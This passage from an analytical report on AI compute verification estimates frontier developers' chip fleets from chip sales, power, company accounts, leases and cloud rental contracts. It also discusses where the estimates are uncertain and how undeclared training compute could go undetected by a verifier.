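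| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 104% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 24% |

The last column is roughly the detection threshold set by uncertainty in the fleet estimate alone, without any error in the developer's declared work. It is approximate because the intervals are lopsided. For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, undeclared work would have to be about as large as the whole estimated fleet before a verifier could detect it reliably. The threshold for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is about 149,000 H100e. At 30% of peak rate, that many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 31 hours.

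#### Why a parent company adds uncertainty

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its compute was in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, and company statements give their chip counts. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had another 110,000 Blackwells. Together these equal 554,000 H100e. The main uncertainties are how much cloud capacity the company also rented and whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly different result, 635,000 with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

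This advantage may not last. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the sites, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Even a verifier who knows exactly how many chips are in the buildings now has to work out how many SpaceXAI itself still uses.

For DeepMind that has always been the main difficulty. Epoch AI multiplies three quantities:

> 4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 69% in operation × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

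The interval for Google's fleet is 4.25 to 5.85 million. The operating share, which allows for chips that Google has received but not yet installed, has an interval of 55% to 88%. DeepMind's share has the widest interval relative to its size, 32% to 67%. Google's finance chief has said that its cloud business uses about half of the company's machine-learning compute. But that half includes Gemini models that DeepMind developed and Google sells to businesses, and the other half includes advertising, search and maps. Even in its internal accounts, Google may not separate DeepMind's compute from the rest in the way an outsider would.

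A similar problem arises with Meta, which owns about 2.3 million H100e and uses much of that capacity to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's frontier laboratory uses between a third and four-fifths of the operating chips, but calls this range "pretty rough". It has little evidence beyond Meta's statements about its priorities and outside analysts' guesses.

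A verifier could avoid the split by drawing up the balance for Google as a whole. The interval for Google's owned fleet is only 32% of the median, but with a median of 5 million H100e that is 1.6 million, about as much compute as DeepMind is thought to use in total. The verifier would also need declarations covering advertising, search and every customer of Google's cloud.

Anthropic has no such parent, but it rents nearly all of its compute and has not published a total. Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this as IT power and assumes that Trainium2 chips drew about half of it. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, so the memo's power figure matters far more.

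An Amazon campus built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic's other chips, that supports a total above one million, but it can't confirm the upper half of the interval.

### Errors that the two methods share

Revenue and electricity are separate kinds of evidence, so comparing them can expose some mistakes. Others affect both in the same way.

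| Source of error | Effect on the estimate from sales | Effect on the estimate from power |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | A price 10% too high gives 9% too few chips | None |
| Peak PUE | None | Using 1.2 when the true value is 1.4 gives 17% too many chips |
| In-house chips | Missing unless someone discloses them | Included in the power, possibly as the wrong chip |
| Resale | Chips counted for the first buyer | Chips counted where they run |
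| Retirement | Retired chips still counted | Retired chips drop out |
| Chip mix | Too much or too little compute | Error in the same direction |
| 8-bit or 16-bit rate | Changes the H100e total | Same change |
| Split between laboratory and parent | Unknown | Unknown |

In-house chips and retirements probably matter little for now. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed, and Epoch AI believes that all the chip families it leaves out add up to less than 10% of the world total. It also does not model retirements, but sales have grown so fast that chips from 2022 are a small part of the stock. The effect of resale is harder to bound. Epoch AI cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered. The missing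 chips may have gone to China, but an estimate from sales would still count them as Megaspeed's.

Not knowing the chip mix is a more serious problem. Suppose a verifier knows that a company spent $1 billion on Nvidia chips in 2025 but not which ones. At Epoch AI's middle prices, the money would buy 39,000 H100e of Hopper chips or 68,000 H100e of Blackwells. Similarly, a site with 100 MW of IT power could hold 69,000 H100e of Hoppers or 121,000 of Blackwells. In both cases, assuming Blackwells when the chips are Hoppers overstates the compute by about three-quarters. Nvidia's price per chip has risen roughly in proportion to power draw per chip, so the spending and power estimates can agree even when the verifier has assumed the wrong chip.

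The two estimates often get the chip type from the same source. When Epoch AI doesn't know what hardware a site contains, it infers the chip type from the Chip Owners dataset, which is based on sales. For xAI it does the reverse and takes the ownership figure from the capacity of the Colossus sites. Agreement between the datasets on xAI would therefore be very weak evidence that either is correct.

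Both methods also use the same conversion to H100e, which depends on the number format. An H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones. The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, counts as 0.26 H100e by its reported 8-bit rate but about 0.35 by its reported 16-bit rate. If a developer declared a fleet of these chips in one format and a verifier counted it in the other, the developer could appear to have about a third more or a quarter less compute than it actually had. Memory and software also affect performance, and Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

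### What a chip registry would remove

Baker and colleagues want chips traced to find hidden clusters. The same tracing could replace most of the estimates above if a registry recorded each chip's serial number, model, owner and location. The verifier would then know the chip mix and could count chips without using prices, revenue shares or PUE. If owners also had to report transfers, scrapped chips and installation dates, the registry would account for resale, retirement and undeployed stock. Chips would need to be registered at the factory, because Google and Amazon can put chips of their own design into service without selling them.

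Records can still be false. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried serial-number stickers, so inspectors would have to test some of the chips. A registry also wouldn't settle whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit rates, but a verifier with exact models and counts could do the calculation for both.

A registry would help much more with some developers than with others. For SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, it would have settled nearly everything except rented capacity. For DeepMind, even if it established both the size of Google's fleet and the share in operation, DeepMind's own share would still be unknown. The 90% interval would narrow only from 1.01–2.55 million H100e to about 1.1–2.3 million, assuming the three factors in the calculation are independent. Narrowing it further would take Google's internal records of which teams used which chips.

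Even a perfect count of the fleet would not make the whole balance precise. In the previous section's example, removing the fleet's 5% standard error lowers the detection threshold only from 28% of capacity to 23%, because most of the remaining error is in the declared training and inference.

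## Fleet size estimated from capital spending, depreciation and leases

Estimating a company's fleet from a chipmaker's revenue requires working out who bought the chips. Using the buyer's own accounts avoids that step. Companies publicly traded in the United States report every quarter what they spend on equipment, what they own and what they have agreed to rent, and an auditor checks the annual figures. But the figures are in dollars, and they combine AI chips with the company's other purchases.

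### The lines that bear on compute

Meta is a convenient example because it reports servers separately from buildings. The figures below come from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the three months to 31 March 2026.

| Line | Amount | Bearing on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in the quarter | $19.8bn | New spending of all kinds |
| Servers and network assets | $106.0bn | AI chips in service, mixed with ordinary servers and networking |
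| Land, buildings and leasehold improvements | $70.7bn | Space, and probably power and cooling |
| Equipment and other | $9.7bn | Little |
| Finance lease assets | $8.8bn | Unclear |
| Construction in progress | $61.0bn | Some chips that are not yet running |
| Operating lease assets | $23.3bn | Rented space, perhaps some equipment |
| Leases signed but not begun | $182.9bn | Future capacity |
| Purchase commitments | $237.7bn | Future capacity, including rented compute |

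Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends in a period on things it will use for years. It tends to lag deliveries because companies often pay suppliers later. At the end of March, Meta owed $16.0 billion for property and equipment it had already recorded, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier.

The property and equipment total is the original cost of all the property and equipment the company still holds. Items not yet in use are recorded as construction in progress, which at Meta consists mostly of data centres, network infrastructure and servers. When a server goes into service, Meta moves its cost to the servers line and starts to depreciate it, spreading the cost over the server's useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it.

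Unlike sales data, company accounts separate installed chips from uninstalled ones and drop scrapped ones. In the first quarter, Meta charged $5.7 billion of depreciation, but its accumulated depreciation rose by only $4.2 billion, so it must have removed old assets on which it had already charged about $1.5 billion. The filing does not show what share of those assets were servers.

A finance lease resembles buying in instalments, and Meta includes the asset in its property and the repayments in its capex. An operating lease resembles ordinary rent and appears on a separate line. Neither is on the balance sheet until the landlord hands over the property, so a lease that has not begun appears only in a note. The same note lists purchase commitments, which are contracts Meta can't cancel.

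### From dollars to chips

Subtracting every other class of property from Meta's total of $256.3 billion leaves the $106.0 billion of servers and network assets. Getting from there to chips takes three figures that Meta does not publish:

- **Networking.** Meta reports it in the same line as servers. The calculation below assumes 10–25% of the line.
- **Servers without AI chips.** Meta also needs ordinary servers to store photographs and run its apps. The calculation assumes that AI servers make up 50–85% of what Meta spent on servers.
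- **Cost per H100e.** At Epoch AI's middle prices for 2025, Nvidia's Hopper chips cost about $25,600 per H100e and its Blackwell chips about $14,700. Adding a quarter for the rest of the server gives roughly $32,000 and $18,000.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network assets | $106.0bn | $106.0bn | $106.0bn |
| After subtracting networking | $79.5bn (25% off) | $87.4bn (17.5% off) | $95.4bn (10% off) |
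| AI servers only | $39.7bn (50%) | $59.0bn (67.5%) | $81.1bn (85%) |
| Cost per H100e | $32,000 | $25,000 | $18,000 |
| **Fleet in service** | **1.2 million** | **2.4 million** | **4.5 million** |

The high estimate is 3.6 times the low one. Cost per H100e affects the result most, and varying it alone gives estimates from 1.8 to 3.3 million. Varying the share of AI servers has nearly as large an effect (1.7 to 3.0 million), while networking matters much less (2.1 to 2.6 million). If the three assumed ranges were independent 90% intervals, the interval for the fleet would run from about 1.6 to 3.5 million H100e. The width of that interval, which sets the detection threshold, is 83% of the central estimate.

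The cost range mostly reflects uncertainty about the mix of Hoppers and Blackwells, which also affects estimates from sales and power. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. If a gigawatt holds 864,000 H100e, as at Abilene, that is $44,000 per H100e, including the building. If servers make up 50% to 60% of that, they would cost $22,000 to $26,000 per H100e, near the middle of the range.

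Chip prices also change for reasons unrelated to computing speed. The same organisation estimates that high-bandwidth memory has grown from 52% of an AI chip's component cost in early 2024 to 63%. H100e measures only arithmetic, so a buyer who pays more for memory gets no additional H100e.

#### Comparison with the estimates from sales

Meta's servers line stood at $98.0 billion at the end of 2025, which gives a central estimate of 2.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's figure for the chips Meta owned at that date is 2.3 million. The match is only weak support for the central estimate, because the low and high assumptions give 1.1 million and 4.2 million. Epoch AI's figure also includes chips that Meta had received but not installed, which Meta books under construction in progress. If AI servers made up a quarter of construction in progress, they would add about 500,000 H100e and bring the total to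 2.7 million.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is harder to assess because it reports a single line for "technical infrastructure". That line was $203.7 billion at the end of 2025, of which about 60% was servers and network equipment, according to edgar.tools (2026), a site that republishes company filings. Applying the central assumptions to that 60%, or $122 billion, gives 2.7 million H100e in service, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about 3.4 million in operation. Google does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on its TPUs, so it probably gets more compute per dollar than Meta does. The two estimates would match at $20,000 per H100e, but they would no longer be an independent check if a verifier adjusted the price to make them agree.

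#### Why total capex is a poor guide

Dividing a company's whole capex by the price of a server overstates how much its fleet grew, because capex also covers buildings and other assets. Meta's gross property and equipment grew by $69.1 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. At $25,000 per H100e, that would be 2.8 million H100e added in one year, more than the central estimate for the entire fleet. But only 43% of the growth was in servers and network assets, while 34% was in construction in progress and 12% in buildings. With the central assumptions, the servers line alone implies growth of about 660,000 H100e.

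Spending has since risen further. Meta (2026) reported capex of $34.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and expects $135–145 billion for the year. Much of this spending will probably be recorded as construction in progress for some time before it adds working chips to the fleet.

### Depreciation as a check

If a company depreciates its servers evenly, the yearly charge should equal their original cost divided by their useful life. Meta has used a life of 5.5 years for most servers and network assets since the start of 2025. Its average balance of these assets in the first quarter of 2026 was $102.0 billion, so the expected quarterly charge is $102.0 billion ÷ 5.5 ÷ 4, or $4.6 billion. Meta reported $4.4 billion, about 6% less. One likely reason is that some servers have outlived their assumed life, so they remain in the balance at their original cost but no longer add to the charge.

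The calculation also works in reverse, which helps when a company reports depreciation but not the cost of its servers. Meta's depreciation charge implies servers and network assets of $96.4 billion (4 × $4.38 billion × 5.5), or 2.1 million H100e with the central assumptions, compared with 2.4 million from the balance. The same method applied to the first quarter of 2025 gives $57.9 billion, 15% below the balance at the end of 2024. The method is therefore likely to give somewhat low estimates, particularly for a fast-growing fleet.

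Depreciation starts when equipment enters service, so a matching charge is evidence that Meta treats the servers as working. It doesn't verify the AI share or the price per chip, the two largest sources of error. The capital spending and depreciation figures also come from the same ledger, so a server that Meta left out of one would be missing from the other.

#### Changes of useful life

When a company revises the useful life of its equipment, its reported depreciation changes even though the equipment does not. Meta lengthened the useful life of its servers from five years to 5.5. This would reduce an even yearly charge on the $68.4 billion of servers and network assets it held at the end of 2024 from $13.7 billion to $12.4 billion. The first charges fall by more, because the company spreads only the cost it has not yet depreciated, and a few extra months greatly extend the remaining life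 of an old server. This may explain part of the 15% shortfall in early 2025.

Amazon did the opposite in 2025, shortening the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. This raises yearly depreciation on $6 billion of such equipment from $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. A verifier who still multiplied by six would overestimate this equipment by 20%. For Meta, multiplying by the old five years would have left about 195,000 H100e out of the March 2026 estimate.

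The estimated life of a building can also change reported capex. BTW Media reports that Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years at the start of its 2027 financial year. Accountants commonly classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least three-quarters of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future data-centre leases will be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. Its expected capex for calendar 2026 fell from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion, so a chip estimate based on the headline figure would have fallen by about 8% even though Microsoft's investment plans stayed the same.

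### Leases that have not begun and purchase commitments

The largest numbers in these filings are for capacity that does not exist yet. Meta has $182.9 billion of leases that have not yet begun, covering data centres, space in shared facilities and some network infrastructure. These leases start between 2026 and 2036 and run for up to 30 years. Only $89.9 billion (38%) of Meta's $237.7 billion in purchase commitments falls due by the end of 2027.

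At the end of September 2026 Meta had $355.7 billion of leases outside its balance sheet, according to Delo.ua's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту*, which cites Bloomberg, and $454.5 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo (2026) in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*. Both totals had nearly doubled in six months. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun grew at a similar pace, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion a year later.

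Dividing these sums by $25,000 would give a very poor estimate, in the millions of chips, because the sums cover other things besides chips. A data-centre lease mostly pays for a building and its power supply over many years, and the tenant may buy the servers separately. Meta's purchase commitments combine rented cloud capacity with servers, data centres, and the headsets and glasses of its Reality Labs division. The total also leaves out some of Meta's long-term renewable energy contracts because they have no minimum volume.

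The notes are more useful for anticipating where capacity will appear. A verifier could ask Meta for the address, power capacity and start date of each lease, then watch for the site to open. Without those details, a verifier cannot tell from a lease total of this size how much compute the company will have in any given year.

### Data centres off the balance sheet

Hyperion, Meta's data-centre campus in Louisiana, belongs to a joint venture in which Meta holds 20%. The partners agreed in October 2025 to fund about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their shares. Meta will rent the buildings from 2029 on initial four-year leases, with options to extend to a total of 20 years. Its first commitment is about $12.3 billion.

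US accounting rules require a company to include such a venture in its own accounts if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's finances and a significant stake in the outcome. Meta judged that these activities were finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it did not control them. It therefore records only its investment ($2.4 billion in March 2026, or about 9% of the planned cost), even though it manages construction of the campus and will use it.

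Meta has also guaranteed part of the campus's value. If it ends or does not renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall below an agreed value, which starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. Meta considers such a payment improbable and has recorded no liability. It puts its maximum possible loss at $46.0 billion, including the guarantee, the lease commitment, the investment and the funding it still owes. Only $2.4 billion of that appears on its balance sheet.

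The omission affects chip counts less than these sums suggest. The leases give Meta the right to use properties on the campus, so it will presumably buy the servers itself and record them in its servers line. The building and its power leave the balance sheet, which affects estimates of capacity based on construction spending. The problem would be more serious if a venture also owned the chips and rented them out, because Meta's servers line would not include them and an operating lease would place them among rented buildings.

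More assets may be transferred in the same way. In March 2026 Meta decided to contribute $1.5 billion of data-centre assets, mostly land and construction in progress, to a third party that would help develop them. The decision immediately reduced Meta's reported construction in progress, although nothing had changed at the sites. A verifier therefore needs a list of every entity that rents data centres to a developer or has agreed to do so, and of the chips each entity owns.

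### What public accounts leave out

Even a perfect figure for Meta's AI servers would cover the whole company. Advertising brought in 98% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and its accounts put chips that select advertisements on the same line as chips that might train an agent. Meta divides its expenses between the cost of revenue and research and development, but each total combines computing costs with other items such as salaries. Its internal allocation of depreciation would be closer to what a verifier wants.

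Quarterly reports also arrive late. Meta published its results for the September quarter on 21 October, so servers installed on 1 July had been running for nearly four months before they appeared in its accounts. The week-long training run in the earlier example would have finished long before the results came out.

Audits might miss large chip purchases because auditors look for errors big enough to mislead investors. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 5% of yearly pre-tax profit. Meta earned $21.8 billion before tax in the first quarter. At that rate over a full year, an error of up to $4.4 billion might pass as immaterial, enough to buy about 174,000 H100e. Running at 30% of their peak rate, those chips could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 27 hours.

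A verifier with legal powers could inspect the company's fixed-asset register, an internal list of equipment with purchase dates and costs, instead of relying on its published accounts. If the register names the model of each server, the verifier no longer needs the assumptions about networking, AI share and price. The register would still omit equipment the company rents.

In the United States, developers without publicly traded shares or bonds generally don't publish any of this, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private throughout 2025. A company that lists its shares must include audited accounts for the past two or three years in its prospectus, then file quarterly reports.

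A developer that rents its chips, however, may have almost nothing on its servers line, so the useful figure is its spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Most of that quarterly spending was for three months' use of chips that belong to someone else, so the right divisor is a price per chip-hour, not $25,000. That price depends on the terms of the developer's contracts.

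## Rented compute: cloud contracts, credits and equity deals

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A provider can also be a competitor. For example, SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

A verifier has to decide whose fleet a rented chip belongs to. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents, at about 300,000 H100e. If the verifier assigned chips by owner, then even if both companies were honest, SpaceXAI would have 300,000 H100e with no declared work, and Anthropic would declare work for which it seemed to have no chips. If the verifier took SpaceXAI's chips from property records and Anthropic's from rental contracts, it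 would count Colossus 1 twice. Chips and declared work balance only if the verifier assigns each chip-hour to the company that decides what the chip runs.

The amount of compute a rental bill represents depends heavily on the price per chip-hour. The nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 would rent about 2.3 million H100e for the quarter at $2 an hour, but only about 900,000 at $5.

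### Contract types

Cloud contracts differ in what the customer pays for, so the same sum can stand for different amounts of compute.

| Arrangement | What the customer pays for | What payment ÷ price gives |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Chip-hours as it needs them, if the provider has any free | Chip-hours taken |
| Reserved | A set number of chips for a set period, busy or idle | Chip-hours delivered |
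| Take-or-pay | At least an agreed sum, however little it uses | An upper limit on chip-hours delivered |
| Cloud credits | Nothing at the time, because it spends a balance held with the provider | Nothing, unless the provider records the credits spent |

Anthropic's contracts with the largest clouds are take-or-pay. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes the "true-up" clause under which it pays any shortfall. If a developer promises to spend $10 billion a year at $2.50 per chip-hour but uses only $8 billion's worth, dividing the full payment by the price gives 4 billion chip-hours. The provider supplied only 3.2 billion and may have rented the rest to somebody else. If a reserved chip stands idle, however, its hours stay in the fleet and count as idle time, because the developer could have used it.

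Chip-hour estimates also depend on when a contract was signed. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly prices had risen about 30% in 2026. A verifier who applied the new price to a bill under an older fixed-price contract would underestimate chip-hours by about 23%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, and pays more per unit for it. Applying the long-term price to those purchases would overestimate chip-hours.

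An outsider can learn little from sellers' accounts, which usually give remaining performance obligations (sales signed but not yet delivered) as one total for all customers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the advisory newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that Google's and Amazon's deals with Anthropic appear in those companies' filings only inside larger totals. The smaller SpaceX deal appears by name. Anthropic also has remaining performance obligations, about $10.8 billion in June 2026 according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), but those cover services that Anthropic owes its customers.

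### From a headline to chip-hours

Anthropic's planned public share sale has made its contracts unusually visible, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, leaves its total compute commitments blank. Published figures vary widely. Forlini (2026) reports up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals and gets $782–807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential version of the filing.

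The estimates differ partly because they combine minimum payments, upper limits, equipment leases and forecasts in different ways. All are far above present capacity. Anthropic recorded $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026, about 1% of the largest total.

Its agreements with SpaceXAI show how much a headline can shrink on the way to chip-hours.

| Stage | Amount | Evidence |
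|---|---|---|
| Headline commitment | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Anthropic's filing |
| Binding part of the signed contracts | At most about $22bn from December 2026 | Cancellation terms |
| Delivered capacity | About $3.1bn a month once delivery is complete | Invoices and handover records |
| Capacity used | Unpublished | Meters and job logs |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms behind the second row. Neither side can cancel before the initial periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left as early as possible, its payments would stop by about the end of June. The seven months from December through June, at $3.1 billion a month, come to $21.7 billion, and a verifier would add whatever Anthropic paid before December.

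The monthly rate has also changed. According to capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus lists $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters. The higher figure in Anthropic's filing presumably includes capacity the companies added later. If the price per chip is constant, a verifier who relied on SpaceX's document would miss 60% of the capacity Anthropic expects to have in December.

A correct monthly bill is not enough to work out the number of chips without the hourly price. If $1.25 billion a month had paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would have been $5.71 per H100e-hour. The true price was lower because the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, though Epoch AI suspected that Anthropic was paying a large premium. At $3 per H100e-hour, the same bill would pay for 571,000 H100e. A handover record listing the chips would give their number without any price.

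Anthropic records the cost of compute as suppliers make it available, so its expenses track delivered capacity. This suits the reconciliation, which starts from how much work a fleet could have done. It is harder to establish how much of that capacity Anthropic used. The company says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, which suggests that few chips stood idle for long. But it runs all its compute as one shared resource and does not publish the allocation, so a verifier would need site records to know what ran on SpaceX's chips.

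### Deals that separate money from compute

Estimating rented compute by dividing a bill by a price assumes that the developer pays in cash and that the price covers only the chips. Either assumption may not hold when a supplier also invests in the developer, lends to it or sells the developer's products.

An investor that runs a cloud can pay for part of its stake in credits, which the developer can spend only on that cloud. Suppose it contributes $1 billion, of which $600 million is credits. The developer's bank account receives $400 million, and no money leaves it when the developer spends the credits. At $2 per chip-hour, a verifier who followed the cash would miss 300 million chip-hours, or about 34,000 chips running for a year. The verifier could recover those hours from the cloud's record of credits spent, but only if it listed hours as well as dollars, because the parties can agree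 to redeem the credits at any price.

Amazon's loans to Anthropic could distort the cash record of sales. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that did not convert into shares because its ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12%. When they fall due, Zinner reports, Amazon can choose to recover the money by set-off, which means paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements. The loans would then disappear from both companies' books without a cash repayment. The compute invoices would be unaffected, so chip-hours could still be calculated from them. But if the reduced payments included Amazon's receipts from selling Claude, bank transfers would understate those sales.

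Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU equipment from Broadcom on five-year leases for about $161.2 billion in rent, and Broadcom is lending it money to pay part of that rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the $42 billion of notes that provide this financing, on which interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic's books should therefore show a lease and a growing debt, and Broadcom's a growing loan, with little cash changing hands for that part of the rent. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion, and the additional $23 billion would be interest that bought no chip-hours. A verifier should work from the lease schedule, which ought to list the equipment and its delivery dates.

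Some financing depends on compute capacity. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones. Each installment would appear as new funding in Anthropic's books and as an investment in Amazon's. It would also be evidence that Anthropic had reached a milestone, though a verifier would need the contract to know how much capacity the milestone required.

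A chipmaker can create a similar link with warrants, which give a customer the right to buy the chipmaker's shares at a fixed price once it has bought enough chips. The warrants act as a discount. If a customer pays $3 billion for 100,000 chips and receives warrants worth $600 million, each chip effectively costs $24,000 instead of $30,000. US accounting rules generally make the seller subtract the value of the warrants from its revenue, so it would report $2.4 billion. Dividing that by the $30,000 invoice price would give 80,000 chips instead of the 100,000 ordered.

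#### Suppliers as shareholders

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, and Anthropic must spend at least six times that amount on Amazon's cloud. Critics call such arrangements circular because the companies that invest in a developer also receive money back from it.

The value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic does not measure compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's April filing put the stake at $74.2 billion, based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic that had since risen to $965 billion. The rising value of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, was the main cause of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. Its operating loss over the same period was $693 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

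A developer's compute expense can still be used to estimate its chip-hours unless the parties have shifted value between the share price and the cloud price. An investor could pay $1 billion more for the developer's shares and charge it $1 billion more for chips, leaving both with the same cash as before. At $2 per chip-hour, the developer would then appear to have bought 500 million more chip-hours than it did. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google has done this, but a verifier would need to see the quantities in the contract to rule it out.

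A supplier's investment in a developer doesn't show that the supplier provides it with compute. An announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and an investor in Anthropic, lists the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix alongside Amazon in an Anthropic funding round. The memory makers produce components for computing systems, and a verifier would find the chip-hours in the records of whoever runs those systems.

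#### Revenue sharing

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar in 2025.

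Anthropic records the fees under sales and marketing costs, and the clouds include their earnings from Claude in much larger totals. Neither set of accounts includes chip-hours, because customers pay for the model's output and the sale does not show whose chips produced it. A verifier would have to ask the cloud which capacity served those customers and who paid for it.

### Chips counted twice or left out

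When Anthropic announced its deal with Amazon, it said it would use some of the additional capacity for Claude in Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models. If Anthropic listed those chips as rented and Amazon listed them as part of Bedrock, a verifier adding up both declarations would count them twice and overstate the size of the fleet.

The opposite error is to leave the chips out of every company's total. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's figures for its own data centres exclude the compute Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Azure customers. Including it might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, with an upper bound of 50%. For a fleet of 1.7 million H100e, that is around 425,000 H100e, with an upper bound of 850,000. Epoch AI thinks that including other clouds' compute would also add roughly 25% to Anthropic's total.

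OpenAI earns revenue from the Azure service but does not control the chips, so the chips belong in Microsoft's balance when the verifier is looking for undeclared agent training. The verifier then also has to exclude the chips' output from OpenAI's declared inference. Otherwise OpenAI could declare inference worth 425,000 H100e that ran on Microsoft's chips, use the same amount of its own capacity for secret training, and still have a remainder of zero.

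Chains of rental make the boundary harder to draw. Google rents capacity from SpaceX and rents out capacity to customers including Anthropic and Meta, so the same chip could in principle appear in SpaceX's property, in Google's rented capacity and in a contract with one of Google's customers. A developer that buys from many suppliers creates a different problem, because each supplier knows only its own part. Anthropic's filing describes agreements with at least eight suppliers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda and AMD). To avoid double-counting chips or missing part of a developer's compute, a verifier needs a single list that assigns each chip to one user for each hour.

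### Cloud providers as record keepers

The providers already hold most of what such a list requires. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers collect data on customers and their workloads for billing, marketing, optimisation and legal compliance, and that regulators could use some of it. They compare the role to that of banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to help prevent money laundering. Applied to the balance, the scheme would work roughly as follows:

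1. The provider establishes who the customer is, including the company behind any subsidiary.
2. It records how many chips of each type the customer had, and for which hours.
3. It reports customers above a size threshold to an authority.
4. The authority adds up each customer's hours across all providers.

Cloud billing records would give a direct count of the chips a developer rents, replacing estimates based on total spending and price. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of Anthropic's chip fleet at the end of 2025 is about twice the lower end. Billing records from Amazon, Google and Anthropic's other cloud providers would remove most of that uncertainty.

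The United States began building part of such a scheme. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, told cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the duty to domestic customers at the frontier. Otherwise, the providers' records would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

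#### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Developers have reason to worry about what their cloud providers learn. Anthropic warns investors that its providers, which also compete with it, can see its prices and commercial terms. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate a workload's type and the compute it used from non-confidential information that they mostly hold already. They would also limit the scheme to the few customers that run very large workloads. Checking finer details, such as which data went into a model, currently requires access to the customer's code and data. Counting chip-hours does not, so confidentiality is a weaker objection to drawing up the balance than to inspecting what a model learned. It would be a stronger objection if competing clouds had to exchange their figures directly, which is a reason to have the authority add them up.

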